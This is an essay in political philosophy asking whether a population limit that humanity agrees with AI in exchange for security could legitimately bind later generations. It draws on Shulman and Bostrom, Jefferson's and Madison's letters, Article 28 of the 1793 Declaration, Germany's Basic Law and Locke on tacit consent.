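# Whether one generation may bind later humans to a population limit agreed with AI

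## What would a population limit agreed with AI ask of people not yet born?

A population limit here means a fixed maximum number of living humans, which humanity accepts as a condition of coexisting with artificial intelligence (AI). The case is hypothetical and comes from a small literature in philosophy and AI governance on how humans might share the world with far more capable machine minds. It raises the problem, familiar to lawyers and political philosophers from constitutions, treaties and public debt, that a lasting agreement outlives the people who make it. If the humans alive today accepted a limit in exchange for their safety, then within a century or so nearly everyone keeping to it would never have agreed to it. Could it legitimately bind them?

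### Why humans and digital minds might bargain

The reason to expect a bargain at all is that digital minds could be copied. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason and choose, whose interests could therefore matter for their own sake. Whether such minds exist, or ever will, is an open question. If they do, anyone with enough hardware could quickly make exact copies of one, and their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.

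Digital minds might also need less energy than humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so whoever had to ration that energy would be choosing between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life. With fast hardware, a digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience far more life in each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency a super-beneficiary.

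This problem arises even without utilitarianism. If AI displaced human workers, governments might introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. If digital minds had as good a claim to it as humans and multiplied fast, an equal payment would have to shrink until it could no longer keep a human alive. Adjusting payments to give everyone equal benefit would not help humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Votes raise the same problem, because a large digital majority would control taxation and property law. Shulman and Bostrom think humans could avoid these outcomes only through some mix of privilege over minds with at least equal moral status and restrictions on how digital minds reproduce.

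Against that background they compare three ways of dividing resources:

- humans receive everything;
- super-beneficiaries receive everything;
- super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom find a split of 99.99% for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans attractive from both sides. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being whoever has it, loses about one part in ten thousand compared with giving super-beneficiaries everything. An ordinary human might find the split more than 90% as good as humans owning everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so much richer than today's, by many orders of magnitude, that 0.01% of it would still be a fortune. The utilitarian's figure follows almost directly from the split, but the 90% is a guess about how little people would value extra wealth once they had a great deal. The argument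 doesn't depend on the exact figure, since each side gives up little by its own standards and lowers its risk of ending with nothing. They add that people might want the compromise as a hedge against moral error, out of respect for moral disagreement, or out of realism about power.

The 0.01% is an illustration, and Bostrom and Shulman have also suggested other figures. Their *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) lists three possible minimums, each with a weaker case than the one before: a fantastically good life for everybody; one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe for each person; and a significant fraction, perhaps 10%, for "incumbent humanity" as a whole. The 10% is a thousand times the 0.01%. The per-person minimum is more interesting here because the total it requires grows with the population. At a quadrillionth each, 10 billion people would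 need 0.001% of the resources, so a human share of 0.01% could be divided among 100 billion people before the average portion fell below that minimum.

Population size also affects the cost of a welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably restrict this, because some people would otherwise create enormous numbers of children they could not support and soon bankrupt any social welfare system. The state might require prospective parents to post a bond covering the child's needs, or issue reproductive permits by quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans with this power would accept such rules, analogous rules may be acceptable for digital minds that have it. The example lends little support to restricting humans who reproduce in the ordinary way.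 Bostrom and Shulman later came close to making this distinction when they wrote that cheap AI reproduction would make rules necessary "in the short run rather than the very long run" if a universal safety net was to survive, and that digital and biological minds may need different rules.

Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AI agents legal rights, answers the objection that such agents would multiply until they had crowded humans out of wealth and power. He replies that humans would use up the world's resources too, only more slowly: a human population growing at 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply by a factor of over 10^43. (Starting from today's population, that is roughly a thousand people for every atom in the Earth.) One remedy he suggests is a coordinated cap on the number of humans or AIs. Another, which needs no cap, is to rely on secure property rights, under which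 scarcity makes each additional mind more expensive and gives people less reason to create one. But whoever creates a new mind may pay for only part of what it will consume, leave the rest to future society, and so keep creating minds after the total cost has passed the benefit.

Barnett's calculation shows that population growth at 1% must eventually stop, but not that a treaty has to stop it, or at what number. Demographers expect the human population to stop growing this century without a treaty.

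### The model agreement

Neither Barnett nor Shulman and Bostrom draft a treaty that caps the human population. To see what one would involve, one has to make it up. The model agreement is an invention of this kind, built for the argument, with terms as blunt as possible:

- There will never be more than 10 billion living humans.
- In return, the AI side guarantees human security and leaves humans 0.01% of available resources.
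- The agreement has no end date.
- Neither side can change it unless the other agrees.

The signing generation is the adults alive at the signing, and the later generations are everyone born after it. The AI side is treated here as a single party that can make a promise and keep it, a large assumption that favours the agreement.

Once the clause on resources has fixed the human share at 0.01%, it is not obvious why the AI side would also want a limit on human numbers. If the human population doubled, each person would have half as much, and the AI side would lose nothing. The reason must lie in what humans would do once they had too little per person. Even if each person began with a million times more than they need, 1% annual growth would reduce that to bare sufficiency in about 1,400 years. Those descendants would then have a strong motive to demand more than 0.01%, and a respectable moral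 case, since they could appeal to need, as Shulman and Bostrom expect fast-copying digital minds to do. On this view, the AI side wants the population limit in order to keep the division of resources from being reopened. If that is the only rationale, it is open to challenge. Humans might offer to renounce any larger share and keep control of their own numbers, and an AI side strong enough to enforce a population limit could presumably enforce the 0.01% share instead.

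A limit on the number of people alive allows fewer births the longer people live. In a population of constant size, the yearly number of births is roughly the population divided by the average length of life. At today's global life expectancy of 73.3 years, 10 billion people could have about 136 million births a year, a little under the record of 146 million in 2012. But Bostrom and Shulman list extreme longevity among the things advanced AI could bring. If people lived for a thousand years, the same limit would allow 10 million births a year, and almost none if people rarely died. The signing generation would therefore be giving up more or fewer future births depending on how long people live, and AI, the other party to the agreement, might soon change that.

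### When a limit of 10 billion would begin to restrict anyone

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates that 8.2 billion people were alive in 2024. It projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by the end of the century. Population Connection, an American advocacy group, reports that the same projection passes 10 billion in 2061. The 10 billion limit would therefore begin to restrict people in about 2061 and would still restrict them in 2100, though at the peak it would make the population only about 300 million lower than projected, or 3% of the permitted total.

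A forecast can easily change by that much. Within a decade, the United Nations cut its forecast of world population in 2100 by about 700 million, more than twice the projected excess over the limit, and raised the probability of a peak before 2100 from around 30% to 80%. Its next revision was due in July 2026, but The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) reports that it has been postponed to 2027, in part because of aid cuts. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, an issue of a newsletter on international cooperation, predicts that the new edition will move the projected peak years earlier, because fertility has fallen suddenly in countries such as Thailand and Chile. If the peak is below 10 billion, the limit might never prevent any births, and later generations would have lost only the option of growing again.

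The United Nations population projection could also be too low. It has life expectancy rising only to 77.4 years by 2054, which doesn't account for the much longer lives that Bostrom and Shulman have in mind. If death rates fell far below present levels, the population would pass 10 billion well before 2061 and keep growing, even if families were small.

On the existing projection, hardly any woman who signed the agreement would still be of childbearing age when the limit began to rule out births. If the parties signed in 2030, the youngest women in the signing generation, then aged 18, would turn 49 in 2061, which is roughly the age at which the United Nations considers the reproductive years to end. By then they would have had three decades of the security gained in return for the limit. Some signers would still be affected, because today's youthful age structure accounts for 79% of the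 growth that the United Nations expects up to 2054, and governments cannot halt that kind of growth on a given date without a very abrupt cut in births. Sensible governments would therefore start reducing births early. Even so, most of the burden would fall on people who were children in 2030 or not yet born.

The limit would also affect some of them more than others. In 63 countries and areas the population has already peaked. In 126 it will probably still be growing in 2054, and in nine of these, including Niger, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it will double between 2024 and 2054. The model agreement sets one total for all humans and leaves them to divide it among themselves. [Re]Group projects more births in Nigeria over the next ten years than in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom together. A rule that froze national shares at the date of signing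 would restrict Nigerian families far more than Italian ones, and later Nigerians could then have a complaint against other humans as well as against the AI side.

### Whom the limit affects, and how

Complaints on behalf of "the young" treat people in quite different positions as one group. Children alive at the signing have interests that adults can see but no say in the agreement, so they belong neither to the signing generation nor to the later ones. Their parents decide for them, as parents do about most things, and adults who refused to sign would also be deciding for them. Because these children exist whatever the adults do, one can at least compare how their lives would go with and without the agreement.

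That comparison does not hold for people born under the limit. Nobody could have consulted them. Many of them would never have existed if the signers had refused, because different couples would have had children at different times. This makes it hard to say that the agreement harms them, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem. Yet they would have to live with permits, quotas or whatever else kept the total down, and they would benefit from whatever security the agreement provided.

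The limit would also prevent some people from ever being born, up to 300 million at the projected peak. They will never exist to have a grievance, so the question is whether a good life that never begins is a loss. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", and anyone who accepts it will see no loss here. They also point out that a strict version would leave people today with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people reject. A total utilitarian does count the missing lives. But those lives could have drawn only on the human 0.01%, and someone who already gives the other 99.99% to digital minds for the sake of the total has little reason to oppose the limit because of them.

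The AI side could avoid this difficulty with its own successors. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve the compromise and who design later digital minds to want the same. They worry that engineering consent this way may be wrong, and they think that doing it to human children, by altering the cells they grow from, would be even more controversial. If humans rule that out, they can teach their children to respect the agreement, but each generation will be able to ask why it should.

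A population limit agreed with AI raises several separate questions for people not yet born. Suppose a village council, with a much stronger army camped on the far bank, promises that nobody from the village will ever build across the river. Eighty years later, a woman with no land of her own wants to build there. The council may well have been right to sign if refusing meant the village's destruction. But she promised nothing, so it does not follow that she would wrong anybody by building. Even if she has a duty to stay on her own bank, it does not follow that soldiers may pull her house down, since there are many duties that nobody may enforce, such as keeping a promise to visit a sick friend. And if the army is still there and still willing to burn the village, she has an excellent reason not to build, whatever the answers to the other questions.

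The model agreement raises the same four questions, and they can have different answers: whether the signing generation may sign, whether later generations have an obligation to comply, whether anyone may force them to, and whether they would be prudent to comply in any case. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about obligation and force. The case for signing could be strong if the alternative were a war that humans would lose, but that would not show whether a couple in 2090 had an obligation to comply.

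Prudence and obligation are easy to confuse here because a breach might endanger everyone. A couple who had a child over the limit, knowing that the AI side would retaliate against the whole species, would be gambling with other people's lives, and that seems wrong even if the agreement has no authority over them. But they would owe that restraint to other people, not to the AI side, and only because of the threat. A victim's reasons for handing over a wallet do not give the robber a right to it. If the AI side lost the power or the will to retaliate, this duty would lapse, and later generations would have to ask whether anything else bound them to the limit. If the parties handed enforcement to what Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots", machines that would enforce a treaty permanently, the threat might never lapse, and people could comply for thousands of years without anyone having shown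 that they were obliged to.

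## Can a dead generation's law bind the living?

The dead-hand objection holds that people now dead have no right to rule the living through law that the living cannot easily change. In 2090, an official might defend refusing a couple a birth permit by saying that an earlier generation made the limit law, nobody has changed it since, and people obey laws older than themselves every day. According to the objection, these reasons are not enough if the living cannot easily change the limit.

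Thomas Jefferson gave the objection its classic form on 6 September 1789, when he was the American minister in Paris and the French were beginning work on a constitution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he asks Madison, a leading framer of the American constitution, whether one generation has a right to bind another. He says that nobody seems to have raised the question on either side of the Atlantic, but he was wrong. The Spanish study *La «constitución generacional» en el pensamiento revolucionario francés* finds precedents in English political thought, and the French National Assembly debated the question while it drafted its constitution.

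### The earth belongs to the living

Jefferson starts from a principle he takes to be self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". In law, someone who holds a thing in usufruct may use it and enjoy what it yields, but may not diminish or destroy it (Lechterman 2023, *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*).

Jefferson reasons from the case of one man and his creditors. When a landowner dies, his land goes back to the society. His son may inherit it only because the society has a law of inheritance, and if that law makes the son pay his father's debts, the duty comes from the law and not from the father. If a father could bind his successors directly, he could use up, in his own lifetime, the land's yield for several generations to come, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson adds that a whole society has no more rights than its members have between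 them, so a generation cannot do together what none of its members could do alone. The heirs of a whole generation are also freer than the son, because no one above them can make them pay. In Jefferson's words, "one generation is to another as one independant nation to another".

Jefferson gives two hypothetical examples, both involving foreign loans. In the first, Louis XIV and Louis XV borrow so much in Genoa that the interest takes the entire yield of French land. Jefferson thinks the French of 1789 would not have had to leave the country and hand it to the Genoese. In the second, Louis XV's generation borrows money and spends it on eating and drinking, on condition that France pays no interest for 19 years and then 12.5% a year for ever. Jefferson thinks their successors would owe nothing.

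The loan with the interest-free start looks uncomfortably like the model agreement, because the limit would also burden the signers very little and then restrict everyone else indefinitely. One difference is that the borrowers use up the loan, while people in 2090 would still be enjoying the security the signers obtained. Madison's reply depends on this kind of difference.

Jefferson then extends the argument from debts to laws. He says a constitution or law lasts only as long as the people whose will made it, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

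A defender of the model agreement can answer that the couple in 2090 would owe their restraint not to dead people but to the AI side, which still exists, has kept its promise and expects humans to keep theirs. But the Genoese bankers still exist too, and Jefferson does not think this helps their claim. He says that people who had paid for hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies had honestly bought "what the seller had no right to convey". So the argument depends on whether the signers ever had the power to give away the freedom of people not yet born, rather than on whether the dead have rights. If the signers lacked that power, they already lacked it when they signed, while they were alive.

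Usufruct also counts against the other half of the bargain. If the living may use the earth but not diminish it, handing over 99.99% of available resources in perpetuity seems a clearer breach than capping the population, at least for resources that humans were already using. Lechterman notes that the word fits awkwardly with the rest of the letter, since a usufruct leaves room for someone else, perhaps even the dead, to keep some rights in the property. He suggests that Jefferson used it loosely, to stress the importance of the living's claims. On that looser reading, the signers could perhaps give away as much as they liked for their own time, but they could not give it away for longer on either reading.

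### How long a law lasts when people live longer

Jefferson tried to calculate how long a generation's debts could last. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could contract a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he limited their debts to the time it would take for a majority of the adults alive at the signing to die. To calculate this, he used a table by the French naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. Its population would stay at 617,703, including 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

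Those figures describe a hard world. Dividing the population by the yearly births gives an average life of under 26 years, and only 10,675 of each year's 23,994 children reach the age of 21. The method is easy to redo for a gentler one. Suppose that the population is constant, as it would be under a limit that humanity had reached, and that everyone lives to exactly age L. There are then equally many people of every age, so the adults fill L − 21 one-year age groups of the same size, and each year the oldest group dies. Half of the adults alive at the signing are dead when half of those groups have gone, which takes

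(L − 21) / 2 years.

At L = 55, the age at which Jefferson's imaginary generation dies, this comes to 17 years, close to the figure he took from Buffon's table. At L = 80, it is 29.5 years. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka put the modern term at 20 years, which looks too short by Jefferson's method.

A model agreement signed in 2030 would thus expire in the middle of 2059, about two years before the United Nations projection reaches 10 billion. The actual expiry would be somewhat later, probably in the 2060s, because the world of 2030 will have more young adults than a stable population has. Either way, the signers' power to bind humanity would end at about the time the limit began to restrict anyone. The AI side could work this out and would have little reason to offer a guarantee of security in return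 for such a promise.

Jefferson would have welcomed the same effect on loans, because he wanted lenders to be wary so that governments would find it harder to borrow for wars. But while being unable to borrow keeps a king from going to war, being unable to make a lasting promise to AI might lead humans into one.

Much longer lives cause a different problem, because the law could last for centuries. At L = 1,000 the formula gives 489.5 years, so the agreement of 2030 would run until 2519. Even that is too low for the first people to live so long, because the formula assumes a stable population, which would already include 900-year-olds. A typical signer in 2030 would be in her forties, with some 950 years ahead of her. If people stopped ageing and died only of accidents, at a rate of one in a thousand each year, half of the signers would still be alive after 690 years, and if nobody died,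 the law would never expire.

Jefferson meant the rule to protect the young against the old, but it would do the reverse if people lived long enough. Agmon points out a "lost generation" in the original scheme, the people who come of age just after one vote on the laws and must wait up to 19 years for the next. If everyone lived to 1,000, a person who turned 21 the day after the signing would wait 489 years. If nobody died, births would have to stop once the population reached the limit of 10 billion, so the only later generations would be the fewer than two billion people born between the signing and that day. Since there are well over five billion adults now, the signers would always be a majority, and the rest would always be bound by them.

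Jefferson never dropped the condition that produces this result. In 1824 he still held that "a generation may bind itself, as long as it's majority continues in life" (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Cartwright*, published by Monticello). His other ground doesn't depend on anyone's death. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval* (1816), he writes that each generation is as independent as the one before it and has the same right to choose its form of government. In the eighteenth century he had no need to choose between the two grounds, since the people who made an old law were soon dead anyway. When lawmakers live for centuries, the two grounds lead to different conclusions, and the independence of the newcomers seems the one worth keeping. If it is wrong to hold people to a rule that they had no part in making and cannot undo, it is just as wrong when the person who made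 the rule is still alive at 600.

A 21-year-old among the very long-lived is in a similar position to a 21-year-old in any democracy today, who lives under laws that older people passed. Nobody thinks all those laws must lapse when she turns 21. She can reasonably ask for an equal vote from then on, with some real prospect of winning over the others. The model agreement denies her this however long anyone lives, because no vote among humans can change it.

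Jefferson's rule could release later humans from the limit, but it could also release digital minds from their side of the bargain. His two tests, whether half of the signers have died and whether the signers have become a minority of the living, give the same result only when the population is constant. Digital minds that copied themselves quickly would soon make their own signers a minority, even if no signer died. If the new minds were then as independent of their predecessors as Jefferson thought the French were of Louis XV, the guarantee of human security might be void long before the population limit was.

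### What the living may owe for a war that never came

*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison's reply of 4 February 1790, calls the idea a great one but politely disputes most of it. Madison divided a political society's acts into three classes: its constitution, laws containing stipulations that the legislature may not revoke at will, and ordinary laws. His objections were mainly practical for constitutions and ordinary laws, but for laws with stipulations he thought exceptions were necessary in theory too. The model agreement belongs with these laws, since humans would have made a promise to another party.

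One of Madison's reasons is that, if the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. The living also receive what their predecessors have built, and these improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". He writes that they can meet this charge only by carrying out the will of the dead that came with the improvements. This seems too strong. Someone who inherits a better house than she could have built may owe her grandfather gratitude, but it is hard to believe that she must also obey his wishes about who may live in it. A few lines later Madison requires only that, in settling accounts between the dead and the living, "the debits against the latter do not exceed the advances made by the former".

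His other reason is that a generation may borrow for the sake of the unborn. His example is a debt taken on to repel a conquest, whose evils would fall on many generations. He thought the American debt of his own day was perhaps mainly for the benefit of posterity. Such debts might take more than nineteen years to pay off, and he saw no injustice in leaving the remainder to the people who would have suffered most from defeat.

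The case for treating an agreement that averts a war with AI as such a debt is in one way stronger than Madison's, because a lost war against far more capable machines might leave no posterity to inherit anything. If the United Nations projection holds, the agreement would also burden the first few later generations only lightly. If refusal really meant a war that humans would lose, the couple in 2090 can't easily complain that the debits exceed the advances.

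But Madison's government borrows from a lender to fight an invader, whereas in the model agreement the lender and the possible invader are the same party. The AI side may be offering only its own restraint, and a robber who holds back from violence has lent his victim nothing. The comparison is stronger if the war would have come from mutual fear, with each side expecting the other to strike first, because each would then have given up something real by signing. It is also stronger if the AI side protected humans from other dangers, such as other machines. Whether later generations have received a loan therefore depends on what the AI side would have been entitled to do without an agreement, and people who see it as a partner will disagree about this with people who see it as a threat.

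A debt also ends. Nineteen years may be too short to repay it, but some number of years is enough, and the population limit has no end date. One might treat each year of security as a new advance, repaid by that year's compliance. That arrangement makes sense, but it is insurance rather than debt, and people can usually cancel insurance they no longer want. Madison's test of debits and advances would then have to be met every year. If in 2400 the AI side had neither the means nor any motive to attack, and nothing else threatened humans, people would be complying with the limit without getting any security in return, so it would fail the test.

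A debt also differs in kind from a population limit, because the living can decide how to raise the money and put most of the burden on those best able to pay. Once a population limit begins to restrict births, it falls on people who want a child and are refused one. Others could compensate them, perhaps very generously, but money may not be what they want. Jefferson had also described the living as masters of their own persons, not only of the earth.

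Madison's worry about lapsing laws is perhaps the most troubling part of his letter for anyone who wants the agreement to expire every generation. He says that if all laws ended on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed them, most property rights would end too. People who wanted to revive the old order would fight violently with people who wanted a new one, and property would lose value as the date approached. A peace that ended on a known date would be worse, because both sides would spend its last years preparing for its end, and any faction that thought it could win would have a reason to block renewal.

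Scholars dispute how far the fear is justified, even for ordinary constitutions. Agmon contrasts the philosopher Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli, who expects instability and perhaps violence before each renewal, with Otsuka, who expects most laws to survive the vote. Otsuka points out that Britain and Israel can change their basic laws by a simple majority but seldom do. The human side of the agreement might well be similarly attached to the status quo, especially if the alternative is war, but there is no comparable record for the AI side.

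The constitutional lawyer David Strauss gives another reason for leaving old law alone. In *Common law, common ground, and Jefferson's principle*, he admits that Jefferson's challenge is very hard to rebut for anyone who believes in self-government, but answers that a constitution settles things. Agreeing on the length of a president's term is often more important than finding the best length, because people can then stop arguing about it. A population limit of ten billion is similar. Nobody could show that it is better than nine or eleven billion, but once both sides have accepted it, reopening it could be dangerous. This gives the living a reason to keep the limit that does not depend on the signers' authority.

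Madison's fear and Strauss's answer both favour a law that continues until somebody changes it. Neither is an argument for a law that nobody can change. (Madison himself thought that people who leave a law standing tacitly assent to it, which raises the separate matter of consent.)

### Article 28

Within four years the French had put Jefferson's idea into a constitution. Article 28 of the National Convention's *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* (1793) says that a people always has the right to review, reform and alter its constitution, and adds: "One generation cannot subject to its law the future generations." Voters ratified the constitution, but the Convention suspended it for the duration of the war and a new one replaced it in 1795, so the article never took effect.

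Article 28 has an advantage over Jefferson's letter because it keeps old law in force and gives the living the power to change it. Since it doesn't make laws expire, it doesn't need mortality tables and works equally well for people who live to 1,000. It is itself a rule for all future generations, but it only preserves their power to decide, and it is hard to see who could object to that.

It is less clear whether the article would forbid the model agreement. It concerns a people's own constitution, not its promises to outsiders, which all kinds of governments make. But article 25 of the same declaration describes sovereignty as inalienable and imprescriptible, meaning that a people can neither sign it away nor lose it through the passage of time. A people that promises never again to decide the size of its population without another party's permission seems to sign away some of its sovereignty.

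### Can a people bind itself through its descendants?

Jefferson treats generations as separate nations. If they are instead one people that lasts through time, then a people that binds its descendants binds only itself, as individuals do when they make promises or hide their cigarettes. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the story famous among political theorists, who usually call this precommitment, meaning that one acts today to prevent oneself from doing what one expects to be tempted to do tomorrow. On this view, the humans of 2030, sobered by a narrow escape from war, bind humanity to a population limit because they fear that some bolder generation will risk everything for a few hundred million extra births.

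Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, accepts that a generation may bind itself. He objects that later generations, unlike Ulysses, did not choose their constraints, so the founders' self-rule becomes rule by others for their successors. Elster also came to doubt the comparison with Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he gave much more weight to the possibility that the makers of constitutions are trying to bind other people rather than themselves. The model agreement is an extreme case of this, because so little of the burden would fall on the people who signed it.

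The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the assumption that the later self is less reliable. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will derange him, but citizens who want to change an old law have usually just come to a different opinion, sometimes after more thought than the founders gave it. Treating their opinion as a temptation decides the argument against them before they have made it. People in 2150 who want a population of 12 billion and believe they have found a way to reassure the AI side may be mistaken, but their judgment is not impaired as Ulysses's was.

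Stephen Holmes defends inherited constitutions differently. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asks how the consent of the governed is compatible with a convention that pre-empts all later consent. Part of his answer is that some inherited rules, such as decision procedures, give people a power to act that they would otherwise lack. A crowd cannot decide anything until it has a settled way of deciding, and a generation that had to choose one first might never get to anything else. Waldron replies that settling on a procedure is not precommitment, since it doesn't exclude any particular decision. Whether or not "precommitment" is the right word, Holmes's argument supports a rule about how humans vote on population size much better than it supports a population limit.

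A defender of the limit could argue that it enables self-government as much as any voting rule does, because humans must survive to govern themselves. This seems right, but it justifies the limit only while humans need it to survive, and people in 2150 would be better placed than the signers to judge whether they still did.

Muñiz-Fraticelli, who defends perpetual constitutions, concedes in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Sunrise, Sunset* that people born under one must acquiesce in its norms with "neither their consent nor their participation". According to Tremmel, he argues that a collection of individuals becomes a "people" only through some norm, so the people cannot have been the source of that norm and have no standing to complain that they did not choose it. Muñiz-Fraticelli adds that later generations overwhelmingly benefit from the constitutions they inherit. Tremmel thinks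 such claims rest on a few Western examples. Some 96% of states have a constitution, but by the count he uses only 11.4% are full democracies, and many of the others use their constitutions to protect the rulers.

Whether or not the argument about norms works for France or the United States, it applies poorly to humanity as a whole, because humans have no common constitution that makes them one people. If the agreement with AI became the first, humanity's founding act as a people would be to give up control over its own size.

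The most attractive defence of the limit draws on Jed Rubenfeld's *Freedom and Time* (2001), which argues that self-government takes time. On this view, a person who followed the will of the moment would not be especially free, because much of what makes a life one's own is making commitments and keeping them over years. A nation likewise governs itself by keeping commitments across generations. People born under the limit might regard it as their own, much as many Americans, in Strauss's description, value their law as part of a project that spans many generations. But a commitment is one's own only if one could abandon it and does not. Someone who keeps a vow because a guard will shoot her if she breaks it may also believe in it, but nobody, perhaps not even she, can tell from her conduct whether she does.

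### Inheriting a rule and being unable to repeal it

These arguments are easier to judge if we distinguish between inheriting a rule and being unable to get rid of it, a distinction Jefferson did not make. Everyone inherits rules, such as those of their language and which side of the road to drive on. This wrongs nobody, but being unable to get rid of an inherited rule may. Tremmel defines a sovereign generation as one with "a realistic chance to live under constitutional provisions of their own choosing", and people can have that chance under a very old law if they have a fair way to replace it.

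Jefferson foresaw the reply that the living can repeal inherited laws, and he rejected it. He said a power of repeal is not as good as an expiry date, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representatives are unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions obstruct every proposal. Agmon, following Otsuka, argues that if a foreign country declared that its laws applied in the United States, but let Americans repeal them by majority vote, those laws would still have no authority there. That is true, but a society always needs some law in force, and its courts, contracts and pensions already depend on the inherited law, whereas nobody needs the foreign one. A fair and usable power of repeal therefore seems to meet most of the dead-hand objection, though not quite all of it.

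Germany's Basic Law of 1949 contains both rules that can be amended and rules that cannot. A German born in 2000 inherited all of it and can help to change most of it, if two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat support the amendment. But article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making federal law, or the principles laid down in articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Article 146 allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether they could then drop the protected principles.

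The best defence of the German clauses is that later generations need democracy and equal dignity to govern themselves, so protecting these permanently takes away little that a later majority could fairly want. The drafters had also just seen a democracy abolish itself. This defence doesn't obviously cover the states' share in federal legislation, and it doesn't cover a population limit, which helps people govern themselves only if it keeps the peace.

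Tremmel reports a study by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai of 735 constitutions, past and present. None was wholly unamendable, but 28% contained at least one clause that nobody could lawfully change. Fewer than 30% of the unamendable clauses in force since the Second World War protected basic rights. They more often protected a form of government, with more than a hundred protecting a republic and some a monarchy. Iran's constitution of 1979 makes the Islamic character of the state unalterable, and Tremmel points out that most Iranians now living were not yet born when it came into force.

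Defenders of rigid constitutions sometimes argue that a determined generation can always revolt. Tremmel calls this the most cynical argument, because revolutions kill people. The argument is even worse for the model agreement, because a revolution would be the war that the agreement exists to prevent, and humans would lose it if the AI side is as capable as the case supposes.

The rules just discussed can be compared by what it takes to change them.

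| Rule | Who must agree to a change | Could the people under the rule change it by themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| A British statute | A simple majority in Parliament | Yes |
| Most of the US Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, in the usual procedure | Yes, with difficulty |
| A US state's equal vote in the Senate | The same, and also the state concerned | Yes, since that state is one of them |
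| Germany's protected principles | Nobody can change them under the Basic Law | At most by adopting a new constitution |
| The model agreement | Humans and the AI side | No |

The Senate clause comes closest to the model agreement, because it gives a veto to the party that benefits. A small state is unlikely to consent to losing its equal vote, but its people live under the same constitution as other Americans and share the harm if it goes wrong. The AI side would not live under the population limit, so it would have no reason of its own to notice if the limit had become pointless or cruel.

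The German clauses are formally more rigid, since nobody has the power to waive them, while the AI side could always agree to a higher limit. If it were generous, the limit might be easier to change than article 79. But humans could not change it without the AI side's consent, even if all 10 billion of them voted to raise it to 11 billion. And if a new German constitution dropped the old principles, no outsider would have a claim against the Germans. If humans abandoned the limit, the AI side would have a claim against them and the power to act on it.

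The veto has some merit even for humans. If later humans could raise the limit without the AI side's agreement, it would be hard to explain why the AI side could not cut the 0.01%, or withdraw the guarantee, without theirs. Humans would be much the weaker party, and the weaker party usually gains more from terms that neither side can change alone. People in 2090 might understand this and be glad of the clause. But it protects them only as long as they cannot leave, so they cannot show their acceptance by choosing to stay.

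## Can people born later be treated as having agreed?

An official in 2090 who cannot justify the limit by the authority of the dead may argue that the living have agreed to it. The couple who want a birth permit never promised anything, but they grew up under the limit, enjoyed the security that came with it and did not object until it affected them. The official may say that this amounts to agreeing. Philosophers use the term "tacit consent" for agreement inferred from conduct, such as staying in a country.

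### Growing up under the limit

John Locke, the English philosopher who made tacit consent famous, argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a man must keep his own promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". He reasoned that a grown son is as free as his father, so the father can no more give away the son's liberty than a stranger's. For Locke, parents have authority over a child only until the age of discretion, after which the child may choose which political society to join.

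Locke then has to explain why the children of subjects owe any obedience. He answers that people who own or enjoy something in a country tacitly consent to its government for as long as they do so, whether they own an estate, lodge for a week or travel on the highway. He thinks people overlook this consent because they give it one by one as they come of age. Someone who expressly consents to join a commonwealth, however, must remain a subject for life unless the government collapses or expels him. On Locke's view, then, the limit could bind its signers more firmly than anyone born later, even though the signers would hardly feel it.

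Locke's account of inheritance looks more useful to the signers. A father cannot bind his son, but he can leave him land on condition that he join the commonwealth. The signers might likewise leave their descendants the human 0.01% on condition that there are never more than 10 billion of them. Jefferson would have denied that the earth was theirs to leave on conditions. Even if it was, Locke lets the heir refuse. An owner who has consented only tacitly may give up the property and join another commonwealth, or found a new one in any part of the world that is "free and unpossessed". The model agreement leaves no such place, because the AI side holds everything outside the human share. Later humans therefore could not decline the inheritance, so they cannot be treated as having accepted its conditions.

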